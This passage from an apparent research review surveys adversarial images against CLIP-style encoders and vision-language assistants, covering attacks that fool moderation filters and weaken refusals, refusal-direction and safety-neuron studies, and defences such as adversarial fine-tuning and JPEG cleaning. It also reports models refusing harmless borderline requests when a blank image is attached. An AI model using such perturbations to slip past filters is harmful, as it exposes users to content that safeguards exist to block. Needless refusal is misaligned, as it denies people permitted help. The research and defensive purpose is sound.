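A search can also start without a photograph. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports images with almost nothing in them that a CLIP model matches to chosen targets. By the strictest measure, which counts only first-place matches, 93.9% succeeded. The rate was 85.5% for DINOv3, an encoder trained only on images, so training with text isn't the cause of the weakness. However, a shared embedding space for images and text makes it possible to choose the target by writing a sentence.

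### Could unnatural closeness serve as a warning?

If photographs never come within 17 degrees of a text, a program could reject any image that does. The cosines of the true pairs in Zhang and colleagues' test had a standard deviation of 0.05, so a cosine above 0.45 would be more than three standard deviations above their average. A program using that threshold would catch practically every image perturbed at the standard limit, but it would probably miss about a fifth of those perturbed at the smallest limit, because their cosines vary more. It might also reject some harmless images, such as a picture with its own caption written in it.

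The threshold fails completely when the search stops early, because the scores look normal. In another test, Zhang and colleagues ended each search once the label had changed. The average cosine with the chosen label was 0.26, slightly below the 0.29 of true pairs, and 98% of the images still received the chosen label.

Stopping the search early limits what a generator can draw from the image's embedding. When the search stopped at a cosine of 0.26, the classifier ranked the target first for 0% of the generated pictures. When the search continued to 0.37, that share rose to 38%. An embedding evidently has to contain more of the target's content to produce a recognisable picture than to make the target's label score highest. A threshold would therefore be more useful in front of a generator than in front of a classifier or search engine.

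An image at 17 degrees from a text has probably crossed the modality gap, so its embedding would look like a text's. A program could also check for that, without knowing the target text. Zhang and colleagues suggest future work on checks based on the geometry of each modality. But an image that stopped at 0.26 probably wouldn't have crossed the gap, so such a check could miss it.

One test for fragile embeddings compares an image's embedding with those of slightly edited copies, such as mirrored, blurred or recoloured ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.88 for ordinary photographs and 0.37 for perturbed images. But perturbed images made to survive file compression averaged 0.78, and their scores overlapped with those of ordinary photographs. Such signs of perturbation are side effects of how far or how carelessly the search moved the embedding, and a search can be set up to avoid them.

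### Does the same image mislead other encoders?

A perturbation exploits details of one encoder, so it may have no effect on another. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, images made for one encoder worked on closely related encoders 88% to 100% of the time, but only 0% or 1% of the time on encoders with a different architecture.

Shared starting weights may explain this better than architecture does. ImageBind and AudioCLIP both extend CLIP encoders that had already been trained, so "closely related" here can mean that one encoder started from another's weights. Images made for a related CLIP encoder misled a partly trained version of AudioCLIP, but not the final version, which has the same architecture. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* reports a result that also fits this explanation. Only 1.1% of its images worked on a second CLIP model with a different patch size, and 0.6% worked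 on DINOv3.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical account of when a perturbation should carry over from one network to another. They consider two networks that give the same output for every input, but whose internal vectors differ by a rotation. A change to the input therefore has the same effect on both. But a change designed for one network's internal vector points in an arbitrary direction when added to the other's. With 1,024 dimensions and a random rotation, its effect on the second network is on average about 2.5% as large, and it is as likely to work against the intended result as towards it.

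The same reasoning applies to dual encoders. If two of them gave identical cosines for every image and text, a perturbed image that misled one would also mislead the other. This would be true even if their embeddings had no numbers in common, because rotating all the image and text embeddings together changes the numbers but not the angles between them. So when a perturbed image works on only one encoder, the two must give different cosines for that image, even if they give similar ones for ordinary photographs. We would expect this if training determines the embeddings of real photographs but leaves those of other images to chance.

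More recent work on VLM assistants also finds that the image encoder matters most. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) reports that perturbations aimed at a specific answer transfer much better between assistants with similar image encoders, and that results vary drastically otherwise. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared assistants that share a language model but have different encoders. Images made for the assistant with an ordinary CLIP encoder cut its caption score from 126 to 3. The other three assistants scored within about a point of normal on the same images, so sharing a language model barely helped the perturbations transfer.

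That comparison overstates how specific perturbations are, because the other three encoders had been trained to resist them. A better test is the reverse direction, in which images made for FARE, a version of CLIP with such training, cut the ordinary CLIP assistant's score to 45 at the larger of two pixel limits. Malik and colleagues describe strong transfer between the two largest encoders, but the caption scores show little of it. Images that cut one assistant's score from 108 to 44 cut the other's only from 110 to 95, a smaller drop than the same images caused in the FARE assistant. All these perturbations were designed to cause any wrong caption, which is easier than matching a particular text.

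One encoder can help to recognise images made to mislead another. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) finds this effect between different versions of CLIP and with ALIGN, a dual encoder with a very different architecture.

But this specificity is only a tendency, so it isn't reliable protection. Zhang and colleagues produced single images that misled encoders with different architectures by fitting the perturbation to more than one encoder. Only 3% of their images worked directly on Titan, a closed embedding model from Amazon, but 42% did once they took Titan's responses into account.

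The clearest counter-evidence comes from *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which reports transfer rates of 0.75 to 0.92 between three driving assistants with different architectures. The attacks used patches, which replace part of the scene and don't have to be invisible, so the results are a poor guide to images that look unchanged. The assistants also differed less in their image encoders than in their overall design. Two use CLIP, and the third, which was somewhat less affected, uses a variant called EVA-CLIP. The paper names shared image encoding as the main reason for the high rates.

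## What can go wrong when the text is harmful?

An image can be pulled toward a sentence about a crime just as it can toward "a photo of a teapot", because both texts have embeddings. An embedding is harmless by itself, and the consequences depend on which system uses it and how.

### Filters, search engines, generators and assistants

The simplest moderation filter compares an image's embedding with descriptions of forbidden content and blocks the image if one is close enough. A perturbation can make this filter fail in two ways, both of which Zhang and colleagues name. The filter lets a violent picture through if the picture's embedding is moved toward a harmless text. It also blocks a holiday photo whose embedding is moved toward a violent text, and the person who posted the photo may lose an account.

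Some current filters use a VLM to label images instead of relying on CLIP's similarity scores. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes ShieldGemma 2, a four-billion-parameter VLM that takes an image and outputs a safety label for each policy. A perturbation could still mislead its image encoder, but one made to change CLIP's scores might have no effect on ShieldGemma 2.

A search or recommendation system may return the wrong item, so a harmful picture could appear in the results of an innocent search. Zhang and colleagues tested retrieval with sounds instead of images. In ImageBind's embedding space, only 13% of unaltered recordings were closest to their own caption. At the three largest of five perturbation limits, 99% of altered recordings were closest to the chosen caption. The test used only 100 recordings, and a large collection would contain more competing captions.

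A generator may draw something that the visible image doesn't show, as happened with 64% of Zhang and colleagues' perturbed photographs. Someone who uploads an ordinary-looking photo and asks for a variation could get a violent picture back. A check on the uploaded photo might find nothing wrong, but a check on the result is more likely to catch the harmful content, which is now visible. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a monitor that examines both the input images and the finished picture. The safeguards in *ChatGPT Images 2.5* also include analyzing input images and prompts together.

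An assistant may act on a meaning that its user can't see. Many assistants process images from strangers, for example in emails or on web pages. Zhang and colleagues also mention accessibility software that describes pictures aloud, and a blind user would have no easy way to notice a false description. In these cases, a misreading is enough to harm the user. In other cases, the user supplies the altered image to get help that the assistant would normally refuse, and harm occurs only if the assistant also complies.

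### A false alarm on thermal images

Zhang and colleagues also tested a harmful target text. They perturbed thermal images of street scenes so that their embeddings moved toward a text describing a crime. PandaGPT, an early research assistant that takes ImageBind embeddings as input, then described the images, and GPT-4o judged whether each description mentioned anything unsafe. According to the paper's table, GPT-4o flagged none of the descriptions of the original images and 68% of those of the perturbed images. The paper's text gives 64%, which may be a copying mistake because the image generation test described just before it has the same success rate.

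This is a false alarm, because the scenes were innocent. A surveillance system that worked this way might send the police after a passer-by. The experiment didn't test whether a perturbation can hide a real crime. It also didn't test refusals, since PandaGPT only had to describe what it received.

The result is also hard to apply to current assistants because PandaGPT works from the shared embedding, the vector that the perturbation had moved, while most assistants today use patch vectors. PandaGPT also worked poorly with ImageBind's thermal encoder, so the researchers passed the thermal images through the ordinary image encoder. The test therefore provides little evidence about thermal cameras. GPT-4o counted any unsafe content, so the 68% may include descriptions of something other than the chosen crime.

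### Why refusals learned from text may not cover images

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, and most of the examples are text. The model's internal vectors then differ between requests it will refuse and requests it will answer. Researchers can summarise the difference as a refusal direction:

w = (average vector of refused inputs − average vector of other inputs), scaled to length 1

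The dot product of a new input's vector with w estimates how strongly that input activates refusal. Visual tokens come from an encoder and a projector, which may not have been part of the safety training. These tokens could therefore carry information about what a picture shows into the language model without moving the model's vectors far along w.

*V-DEAL* (2026) reports this pattern for video in six VLMs. Harmful videos with harmless questions generally scored higher along the refusal direction than harmless text, but usually lower than explicitly harmful text. The harmful content evidently shifted the models' activations toward refusal, but often not enough to make them refuse.

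Early evidence showed that even harmless images can make a model's answers less safe. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) paired each of 1,110 harmful questions with a harmless picture that wasn't needed for the answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the questions without the picture and 61.5% with it. The presence of visual tokens mattered far more than what they represented, since the rate was still 56.9% with a blank image but only 5.5% when a caption replaced the picture.

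The same study found that inputs with and without an image formed separate groups among the language model's internal vectors. To test whether this shift caused the unsafe answers, the researchers subtracted it:

corrected vector = h(question, picture) + h(question) − h(question, meaningless image)

Here h is the internal vector for the given input. When the shift was calculated separately for each question, unsafe answers fell from 61.5% to 3.2%. This supports the explanation, but less strongly than it appears to. If the picture is the meaningless image, the first and last terms cancel, leaving the vector for the question without an image, and the model already refused the questions in that form. The real pictures were irrelevant to the questions, so something similar may have happened with them. Still, the correction didn't simply erase the images, since LLaVA's scores on two ordinary tests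 fell by only about two points.

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) reaches a similar diagnosis using classifiers trained on internal vectors. The classifiers could separate safe from unsafe text requests but had difficulty when the requests included images. The paper concludes that images shift the vectors so that inputs seem safer than they are.

If distance from text is the problem, models whose visual tokens lie farther from text should be less safe. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.71 between this distance and the rate of unsafe answers. This distance is between visual and text tokens inside the assistant, so it isn't CLIP's modality gap. But the paper compared only about five models, and with five points, chance alone would produce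 a correlation this strong nearly one time in five. Its second experiment, which trained the projector to bring visual tokens closer to text tokens, is better evidence. This training reduced the unsafe rate by up to 16.3% without using any safety examples.

### Newer models

All these image results except *V-DEAL*'s come from papers that studied early open assistants such as LLaVA-1.5, or from a period when such models were typical. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten newer open models with 472 harmful topics. They combined different images with three kinds of written request: an openly harmful one, an unrelated harmless one, and a neutral one asking for help with the activity in the picture. The table shows how often five of the models refused (in %):

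| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, blank image | Neutral request, harmful picture | Neutral request, harmful words in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

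Blank images no longer make models much less safe. The largest drop among the ten models was 7.4 percentage points, whereas LLaVA's unsafe answers rose from 1.9% to 56.9%. The two studies used different questions, and Li and colleagues chose topics that models reliably refuse in text, but a difference this large probably reflects real progress.

The remaining weakness is with harm that appears only as a scene in the picture. All ten models refused less often in these cases than when the picture contained harmful words. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on text, including text that the model reads from an image. But a scene is often more ambiguous than a sentence, so some of the missing refusals may come from models that didn't recognise the harm, or from pictures that could reasonably be read as innocent.

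The researchers then looked for the neurons responsible by replacing one neuron's output at a time with its average on harmless requests and measuring whether refusal became less likely. For text, they found 48 to 130 of these neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total. Switching them all off together reduced refusals of openly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average. It also reduced refusals by 20 points when only the picture was harmful, so harmful pictures activate some of the same neurons.

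The same search with harmful pictures found between zero and nine neurons per model. Switching them off had no consistent effect on a separate set of images. Li and colleagues infer that visual safety is spread over many neurons. As further evidence, they removed whole directions from the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-VL. The effect on text refusals levelled off after about five directions, while the effect on image refusals kept growing up to 50. This second result is less convincing, because removing the five text directions lowered refusals by only five points, so those directions may have missed most of what produces text refusals.

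The kind of answer requested also matters. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares harmful questions about an image with matching requests to locate something in it. In both models tested, the location requests were closer to the harmless end of the refusal direction than the questions were. In one model, further training moved the harmful location requests from 0.08 to 0.49 along that direction, and harmless ones only from 0.04 to 0.11. Safety training evidently doesn't extend automatically to every form of request, even when the image stays the same.

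### When an image causes extra refusals

A weaker refusal isn't the only possible effect of adding an image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank image to harmless requests and measured how often four commercial models refused them. The borderline requests were harmless questions that sound suspicious:

| Model | Neutral requests, without → with the image | Borderline requests, without → with the image |
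|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% |

Adding a blank image made three of the models much more likely to refuse sensitive questions, even though the image contained no information about the request. The refusal rate also changed with the image's colour and size. Extra caution could be sensible if people attach images to harmful requests more often, but it should not depend on those properties. Telling the models to disregard the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase.

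The open model Qwen3-VL-8B showed an effect of similar size when the researchers ran it on their own computers, so a company's external filter can't be the only cause. Adding an equal amount of meaningless text didn't make it refuse more often, so the length of the input wasn't the cause. Three other open models didn't show this effect on harmless requests.

The extra caution helped on borderline requests that really were harmful. The blank image reduced unsafe answers to them by 5 to 18 percentage points, the opposite of its effect on LLaVA. Perhaps developers have trained newer models to be careful with images, and the models learned to react partly to the presence of an image instead of its content. The experiment can't confirm this, because the training data isn't public.

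Safety instructions can cause a related problem. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) reports that VLMs given such instructions often decline questions whose answers are plainly visible in the picture, although they answer the same questions correctly without the instructions.

### From closeness to compliance

In the most serious scenario, an image's embedding moves close to that of a harmful text, an assistant interprets the image as having the text's meaning, and the assistant then helps with something it would refuse if the user asked in words.

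The first step has strong evidence in dual encoders, though most assistants don't use the vector measured there.

There is some evidence for the second step, which the thermal-image experiment shows in PandaGPT. But an image close enough to its target to mislead one system may not be close enough for another. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, images that only just misled a classifier failed to make a generator produce the target. Malik and colleagues' tests, in which perturbed images ruined captions, show that newer assistants can misread such images, but there any wrong description counted as a success, whereas an attacker here needs a specific one.

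For the third step, Li and colleagues' results show that an assistant can recognise harmful content in an ordinary picture and still fail to refuse. But if a perturbed image's visual tokens closely resembled harmful words, they might trigger refusal more strongly than an ordinary picture does, as harmful words inside a picture did in all ten models. A more successful second step could therefore make the third less likely.

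Crafted images have weakened refusals in published tests. This doesn't prove that all three steps took place, because even a blank image weakened LLaVA's refusals, and a blank image has no harmful meaning to read. To establish the whole chain, an experiment would have to measure how close the image and text embeddings are, how the assistant describes the image, and how it responds to a request, all in the same system, and compare these results with the effects of an unrelated perturbation of the same size.

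### What developers report about image inputs

Developers' safety reports give only a partial answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and images. OpenAI says that Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The description of these tests doesn't mention perturbed images, so a good score doesn't necessarily mean that the model resists them. The card covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, in a separate evaluation.

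Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports a change of −0.33% in image-to-text safety compared with Gemini 3.0 Pro. For text, the change is +0.10%, with the note "non-egregious". The note suggests that the figures count violations, in which case the model improved slightly on images. But the card also describes its scores as changes in performance, which would mean the model got slightly worse on images. The change alone doesn't show how often either model gives an unsafe answer.

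### Harmful associations learned from web data

An image can also be too close to a harmful text even if nobody altered the image. Contrastive training moves images toward the words that accompany similar images on the web, and those words include insults and stereotypes. In OpenAI's early test, CLIP gave some ordinary portrait photographs labels such as "criminal".

Researchers usually measure these associations with two lists of words:

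association = (average cosine with pleasant words) − (average cosine with unpleasant words)

They then compare the averages for two groups of images. As with the snow direction, the modality gap mostly cancels.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reviews several such studies. In one, CLIP associated images representing Islam more strongly with words such as "terrorist", and images representing Christianity with words such as "peace". In another, images of professional women were closer to sexual descriptions than images of professional men. A 2023 study by Janghorbani and de Melo found that CLIP linked images representing homosexuality with "vulgar" and images representing heterosexuality with "blissful".

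These differences can affect each of the four kinds of system. A filter that uses cosines may block one group's harmless photographs more often, and a search for an insulting word may return pictures of that group. Altered images could make this worse, because if a photograph's embedding is already closer to a harmful label, it needs a smaller turn and a weaker perturbation might be enough. This follows from the geometry, but the size of the effect would depend on how large the bias is compared with the roughly 12 degrees that separate a true label from a random one.

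Better training doesn't necessarily remove the associations. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) compares many vision-language encoders and finds that their training data predicts their biases. In tests without people, more accurate encoders often had stronger associations, such as pleasant words with musical instruments and unpleasant words with weapons (a correlation of 0.78). This would make sense if better encoders learn the patterns in their data more thoroughly. In the tests on gender, more accurate encoders associated men more strongly with pleasant words. These are correlations across existing models, so they don't show that accuracy itself causes the bias.

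Efforts to make encoders safer can introduce biases, because someone has to decide which texts and images count as harmful. *ShieldCLIP* (2026), which presents a method for reducing harmful content in systems built on CLIP, takes its definition of harm from automated classifiers and language models trained on web data. It acknowledges that this definition may reflect cultural biases and could marginalise some communities. An encoder corrected this way might let through more violent pictures of one kind and block more innocent pictures of another, and an overall safety score would not show that this had happened.

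## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Small perturbations mislead CLIP because its embeddings move too easily, so the most direct defence is to train the image encoder so that they move less. This training protects the encoder against very small perturbations but makes it perform worse on ordinary images. Closing the modality gap helps against random noise, but nobody has shown that it helps against adversarial images.

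### Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial fine-tuning is further training of a finished encoder on adversarial images. For each training image x, a program searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss L most without changing any pixel value by more than a limit ε. It then adjusts the encoder's weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Together the two steps form a min-max problem:

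minimise over θ: average over x of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ)) ]

Here f_θ is the encoder. A limit of 4/255 lets each pixel value change by up to four brightness levels.

The search has to start again after every change to the weights, because perturbations that worked against the old encoder may not work against the new one. Each training step therefore takes several times as much compute as an ordinary one, which is the main reason for starting from a pretrained CLIP model instead of training a robust one from scratch. The search also finds only an approximate maximum, so an encoder with a low training loss resists the perturbations this search can find but may still be vulnerable to those found by a stronger search.

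### Class names or the original embedding

Mao and colleagues published the first method of this kind for CLIP, TeCoA, in 2023. Its loss uses the embeddings t₁, t₂, … of sentences such as "a photo of a dog", one for each class in the training set:

L_TeCoA = −log [ exp(cos(f_θ(x + δ), t_y)) / Σₖ exp(cos(f_θ(x + δ), tₖ)) ]

The correct class is y. This is half of CLIP's contrastive loss, with class names in place of captions and the temperature left out for brevity. The text encoder stays frozen.

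FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, uses no text at all. It keeps a frozen copy of the original image encoder, f₀, and penalises the distance between the new embedding of the perturbed image and the old embedding of the clean one:

L_FARE = |f_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x)|²

Suppose, for example, that "dog" has the embedding (1, 0, 0), "cat" has (0, 1, 0), and the third number indicates whether there is snow. A perturbation moves the embedding of a photograph of a dog in snow from (0.6, 0, 0.8) to (0.6, 0, −0.8). Its cosines with "dog" and "cat" are still 0.6 and 0, so TeCoA's loss doesn't change, but FARE's loss rises from 0 to 1.6² = 2.56. TeCoA therefore allows the encoder to lose information that the class names don't mention, while FARE penalizes any change to the embedding.

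FARE doesn't need texts because a small change in an image's embedding can only slightly change its similarity to any text. For vectors of length 1, moving an embedding by a distance d changes its cosine with any text by at most d. In the earlier estimate for ImageBind, a typical photograph was about 0.2 away from the boundary between its own label and a random one, so a FARE loss below 0.2², or 0.04, would keep it on the right side.

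Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, measured the effect of the two searches on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. TeCoA's search cut the average cosine similarity with the class sentence from 0.285 to 0.120, but with a detailed caption only from 0.313 to 0.203. FARE's search cut them to 0.170 and 0.157 respectively. TeCoA therefore mostly trains an encoder to resist changes that lower an image's similarity to its class sentence.

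### Replacing the encoder inside an assistant

The projector in an assistant such as LLaVA is trained on the outputs of one particular encoder. If another encoder gives nearly the same outputs for the same pictures, the projector and the language model should still work. FARE's loss penalises differences from the original encoder's outputs, so a developer can swap in a FARE encoder without retraining the rest. TeCoA's loss doesn't include this constraint. FARE's loss constrains only the whole-image embedding, however, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors. These come from the same layers and evidently change less than they would with TeCoA.

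Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, tested the swap in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They also proposed a new method, DAFT, which adds a caption term to FARE's loss:

L_DAFT = max(cos(f_θ(x + δ), wrong caption) − cos(f_θ(x + δ), right caption) + a, 0) + γ × L_FARE

The numbers a and γ set how large a lead the right caption needs and how much FARE's part counts. For a fair comparison, they trained all the methods on COCO. The classification scores come from the encoder alone, and the others from LLaVA with the new encoder in place:

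| Test | Pixel limit | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | DAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, 11 datasets (%) | clean images | 76.4 | 40.4 | 58.3 | 57.4 |
| | 2/255 | 0.0 | 26.9 | 37.7 | 38.9 |
| | 4/255 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 21.6 | 23.0 |
| Captions, COCO and Flickr30k (CIDEr) | clean images | 102.4 | 64.7 | 82.7 | 80.8 |
| | 2/255 | 5.9 | 26.6 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| | 4/255 | 3.1 | 20.9 | 30.6 | 32.7 |
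| Questions, 4 datasets (%) | clean images | 55.3 | 43.0 | 48.1 | 47.5 |
| | 2/255 | 2.5 | 26.1 | 29.0 | 30.1 |
| | 4/255 | 0.4 | 21.3 | 23.6 | 24.5 |

The original encoder fails on perturbed images, and FARE restores a good part of its ability. On clean images, however, FARE lowers classification accuracy by 18 percentage points and the caption score by about a fifth. The loss is worst for reading. On TextVQA, which asks about words in the picture, accuracy on clean images fell from 45.3% to 26.4%. Recognising letters requires fine detail, which this training probably teaches the encoder to rely on less. But accuracy rose from 38.8% to 42.6% on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs.

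DAFT scores one or two points higher than FARE on perturbed images and loses slightly less than that on most clean ones. FARE's part of the loss contributes more than the caption term. Alone, it gave 37.7% accuracy in the classification test at 2/255, compared with 33.7% for the caption term alone. The choice of wrong caption is also critical, and DAFT uses the one in the batch that is most similar to the perturbed image. When Wang and colleagues used the least similar one instead, accuracy dropped to 0.2%, because the encoder has nothing to correct when the caption is already far from the image.

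These tests count any wrong answer as a failure. An attacker who needs the image to match one chosen text has a harder task, so the encoders may withstand such attacks better than the table suggests.

### Richer texts and web data

Several recent methods keep the min-max training but change what the encoder must preserve. QT-AFT, by Waseda and colleagues, combines FARE's loss with a contrastive loss on detailed captions of about 50 words, which a VLM writes for each image. The later DAFT paper describes a very similar method but claims to be the first to use descriptive captions in this way.

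Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, perturbed images of six kinds of animal to make them less similar to "A photo of a {label}". All the images became less similar to that sentence, but only 64.8% became less similar to descriptions of the animals' appearance, and some became more similar. Training on such images mainly teaches an encoder to resist perturbations aimed at that one sentence. The researchers' method, SAFT, instead trains the encoder on images perturbed to reduce their average similarity to five descriptions of their class. A language model writes the descriptions, and a filter discards those whose embeddings are far from the class name's, since language models sometimes invent features.

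Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that class labels are the wrong training material because CLIP learned from web captions. Their method, AdvFLYP, continues CLIP's original contrastive training, using a million image-text pairs from the web with the images perturbed. It also penalises drift in the embeddings and in the matching scores. The first penalty mainly preserved accuracy on clean images, and the second mainly improved resistance to attacks.

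Each paper compares its method with older ones on its own collection of datasets. All the scores below for perturbed images come from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong tests:

| Test | Method | Clean images (%) | Perturbed images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseda and colleagues: 16 datasets, limit 4/255 | TeCoA | 43.3 | 21.8 |
| | FARE | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| | QT-AFT | 51.6 | 25.8 |
| Xing and colleagues: 14 datasets, limit 1/255 | Original CLIP | 62.0 | 0.05 |
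| | TeCoA | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| | FARE | 59.5 | 21.0 |
| | AdvFLYP | 55.8 | 37.7 |
| Zhang, Huang and colleagues: 15 datasets, limit 1/255 | TeCoA | 43.1 | 23.6 |
| | TGA-ZSR | 54.6 | 28.9 |
| | SAFT | 55.3 | 30.1 |

Scores from different blocks aren't comparable, because the datasets, training images, CLIP versions and limits differ. Within each block, the new method scores one to six points higher on perturbed images than the best older method shown. Even with the new methods, the encoders are still easy to mislead, as they get well over half of the perturbed images wrong.

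The gains are better established than the explanations for them. Waseda and colleagues conclude that adjectives and adverbs in captions help, because removing them lowered accuracy on perturbed images from 25.8% to 24.3%. But captions reduced to their nouns, which also lack adjectives and adverbs, gave 25.6%. Replacing captions with class labels had a clearer effect, lowering accuracy to 23.3%.

With a larger CLIP model, QT-AFT still does better than FARE on perturbed images if one medical dataset, PCAM, is left out. Over the other 11 datasets at 4/255, QT-AFT averaged 24.3% and FARE 23.5%. With PCAM included, QT-AFT averaged 24.7% and FARE 25.5%. On PCAM, where the task is to tell whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, FARE scored 48.0% on both clean and perturbed images, as it would if it gave every image the same answer. An encoder that did this would be unaffected by perturbations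 but useless for detecting tumours.

The training data also affect which images an encoder does well on. PMG-AFT, an earlier method trained on ImageNet, scored 39.4% on perturbed ImageNet photographs at 1/255 under PGD, a simpler standard test, while AdvFLYP scored 31.2%. AdvFLYP was slightly ahead on all four collections that show similar objects in different kinds of picture, such as sketches. A developer who knows what images the system will receive may therefore prefer to train on similar ones.

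### When a defence only looks strong

A defence's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. Xing and colleagues found that TGA-ZSR, a 2024 method that uses text to guide the encoder's attention, was 37.9% accurate under PGD but 0.07% accurate under AutoAttack, on the same datasets and with the same perturbation limit of 1/255. The training probably made harmful perturbations harder for PGD, the simpler attack, to find, but did not remove them.

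But at the same limit, Zhang, Huang and colleagues report 28.9% for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack. They trained it on fewer images, and their test datasets only partly overlap with the other group's, but neither difference obviously explains such a large gap. One of the two groups may not have run the method or the test as its developers intended. SAFT's advantage over TGA-ZSR also falls from 3.9 points under PGD to 1.2 under AutoAttack, the stronger test.

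Even the ranking of TeCoA and FARE on perturbed images varies between papers. FARE was far ahead in Wang and colleagues' comparison and far behind in Xing and colleagues'. The choice of training images and perturbation limit may explain the difference, but the papers don't establish this. FARE keeps more accuracy on clean images than TeCoA in all of the papers.

Resistance also falls quickly as the limit grows. AdvFLYP's accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.7% at 1/255, 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255. Its training used only the 1/255 limit, and training at a larger one would probably help but reduce clean accuracy further. The perturbed images that came within 17 degrees of an unrelated text had a limit of 16/255, and none of these papers reports a test at that size.

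### Making the text encoder robust too

Small changes can move a text's embedding as well as an image's. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) adapted FARE to text in *Robustness in Both Domains*. Their method, LEAF, changes a character in a sentence and trains the text encoder to give the altered sentence the embedding that the original had.

They measured image classification on ImageNet and the sorting of news items by topic on AG-News. The news test matches each text with pictures that stand for the topics, so both encoders affect the score. The results for one of CLIP's larger versions were (in %):

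| Robust encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | AG-News, clean | AG-News, one character changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| Image only (FARE) | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Text only (LEAF) | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| Both | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

Each encoder protects only its own input. The drop in performance looks small here. FARE loses under two points on clean ImageNet photographs, compared with 18 in Wang and colleagues' classification test. But FARE's developers trained it on ImageNet, so it should lose least on this test.

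Training an encoder to ignore small changes can make it miss changes in meaning. Changing one letter can turn "cat" into "car", and an encoder that gives both the same embedding can't tell them apart. Training LEAF on any change of character reduced its accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs to 65.5%. Excluding changes that produce a new English word avoided most of the loss. Images present the same difficulty, but there is no dictionary to show which pixel changes matter.

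LEAF also improved text-to-image search on COCO when queries were altered. With two characters of each query changed, the right image ranked first for 40.2% of queries when both encoders were robust, up from 30.7%. With unaltered queries, the share fell from 49.1% to 48.7%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and warn that changing an image and a text together, which they didn't test, might still defeat them.

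### Cleaning the image first

Input cleaning is meant to remove the perturbation from the image without changing the encoder. JPEG compression is an obvious candidate because it discards fine detail that people hardly notice. Zhang and colleagues, who made the photographs with "teapot" embeddings, compressed their perturbed images before encoding them. The share that received the chosen label fell from 100% to 5% with ImageBind and to 27% with AudioCLIP.

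Those figures are for an adversary who doesn't know about the compression. When the researchers made new images with compression in mind, 88% and 94% still received the chosen label after compression. A defence therefore needs testing against an adversary who knows how it works, because a test with the old images shows only that it stops images made without the defence in mind.

Compression still had some effect on the new images. With ImageBind, their average cosine similarity to the target was 0.40 after compression, while the original perturbed images averaged 0.77 before compression. A similarity of 0.40 is enough to mislead a classifier, but perhaps not always a generator, which needs a closer match.

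Compression takes little computation, but it also changes the embeddings of ordinary photographs. The ImageBind embeddings of an ordinary photograph and its compressed copy had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees. The paper doesn't report how many ordinary photographs changed their label as a result. A more elaborate form of cleaning uses a second network to redraw each image. Zhang and colleagues point out that one such method, Defense-GAN, has been tested only on handwritten digits, and that the redrawing network could lose important features or be fooled itself.

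The alternative to testing against ever better adversaries is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within some limit moves the embedding far. Zhang and colleagues doubt that any single limit would suit all images. They show a change of more than 0.3 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, that leaves a picture looking much the same, and a smaller change that makes it visibly different. A low limit would not cover the first change, while a high one would force the encoder to ignore the second. They know of no multimodal embedding with such a guarantee in practice.

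### Moving unsafe content elsewhere

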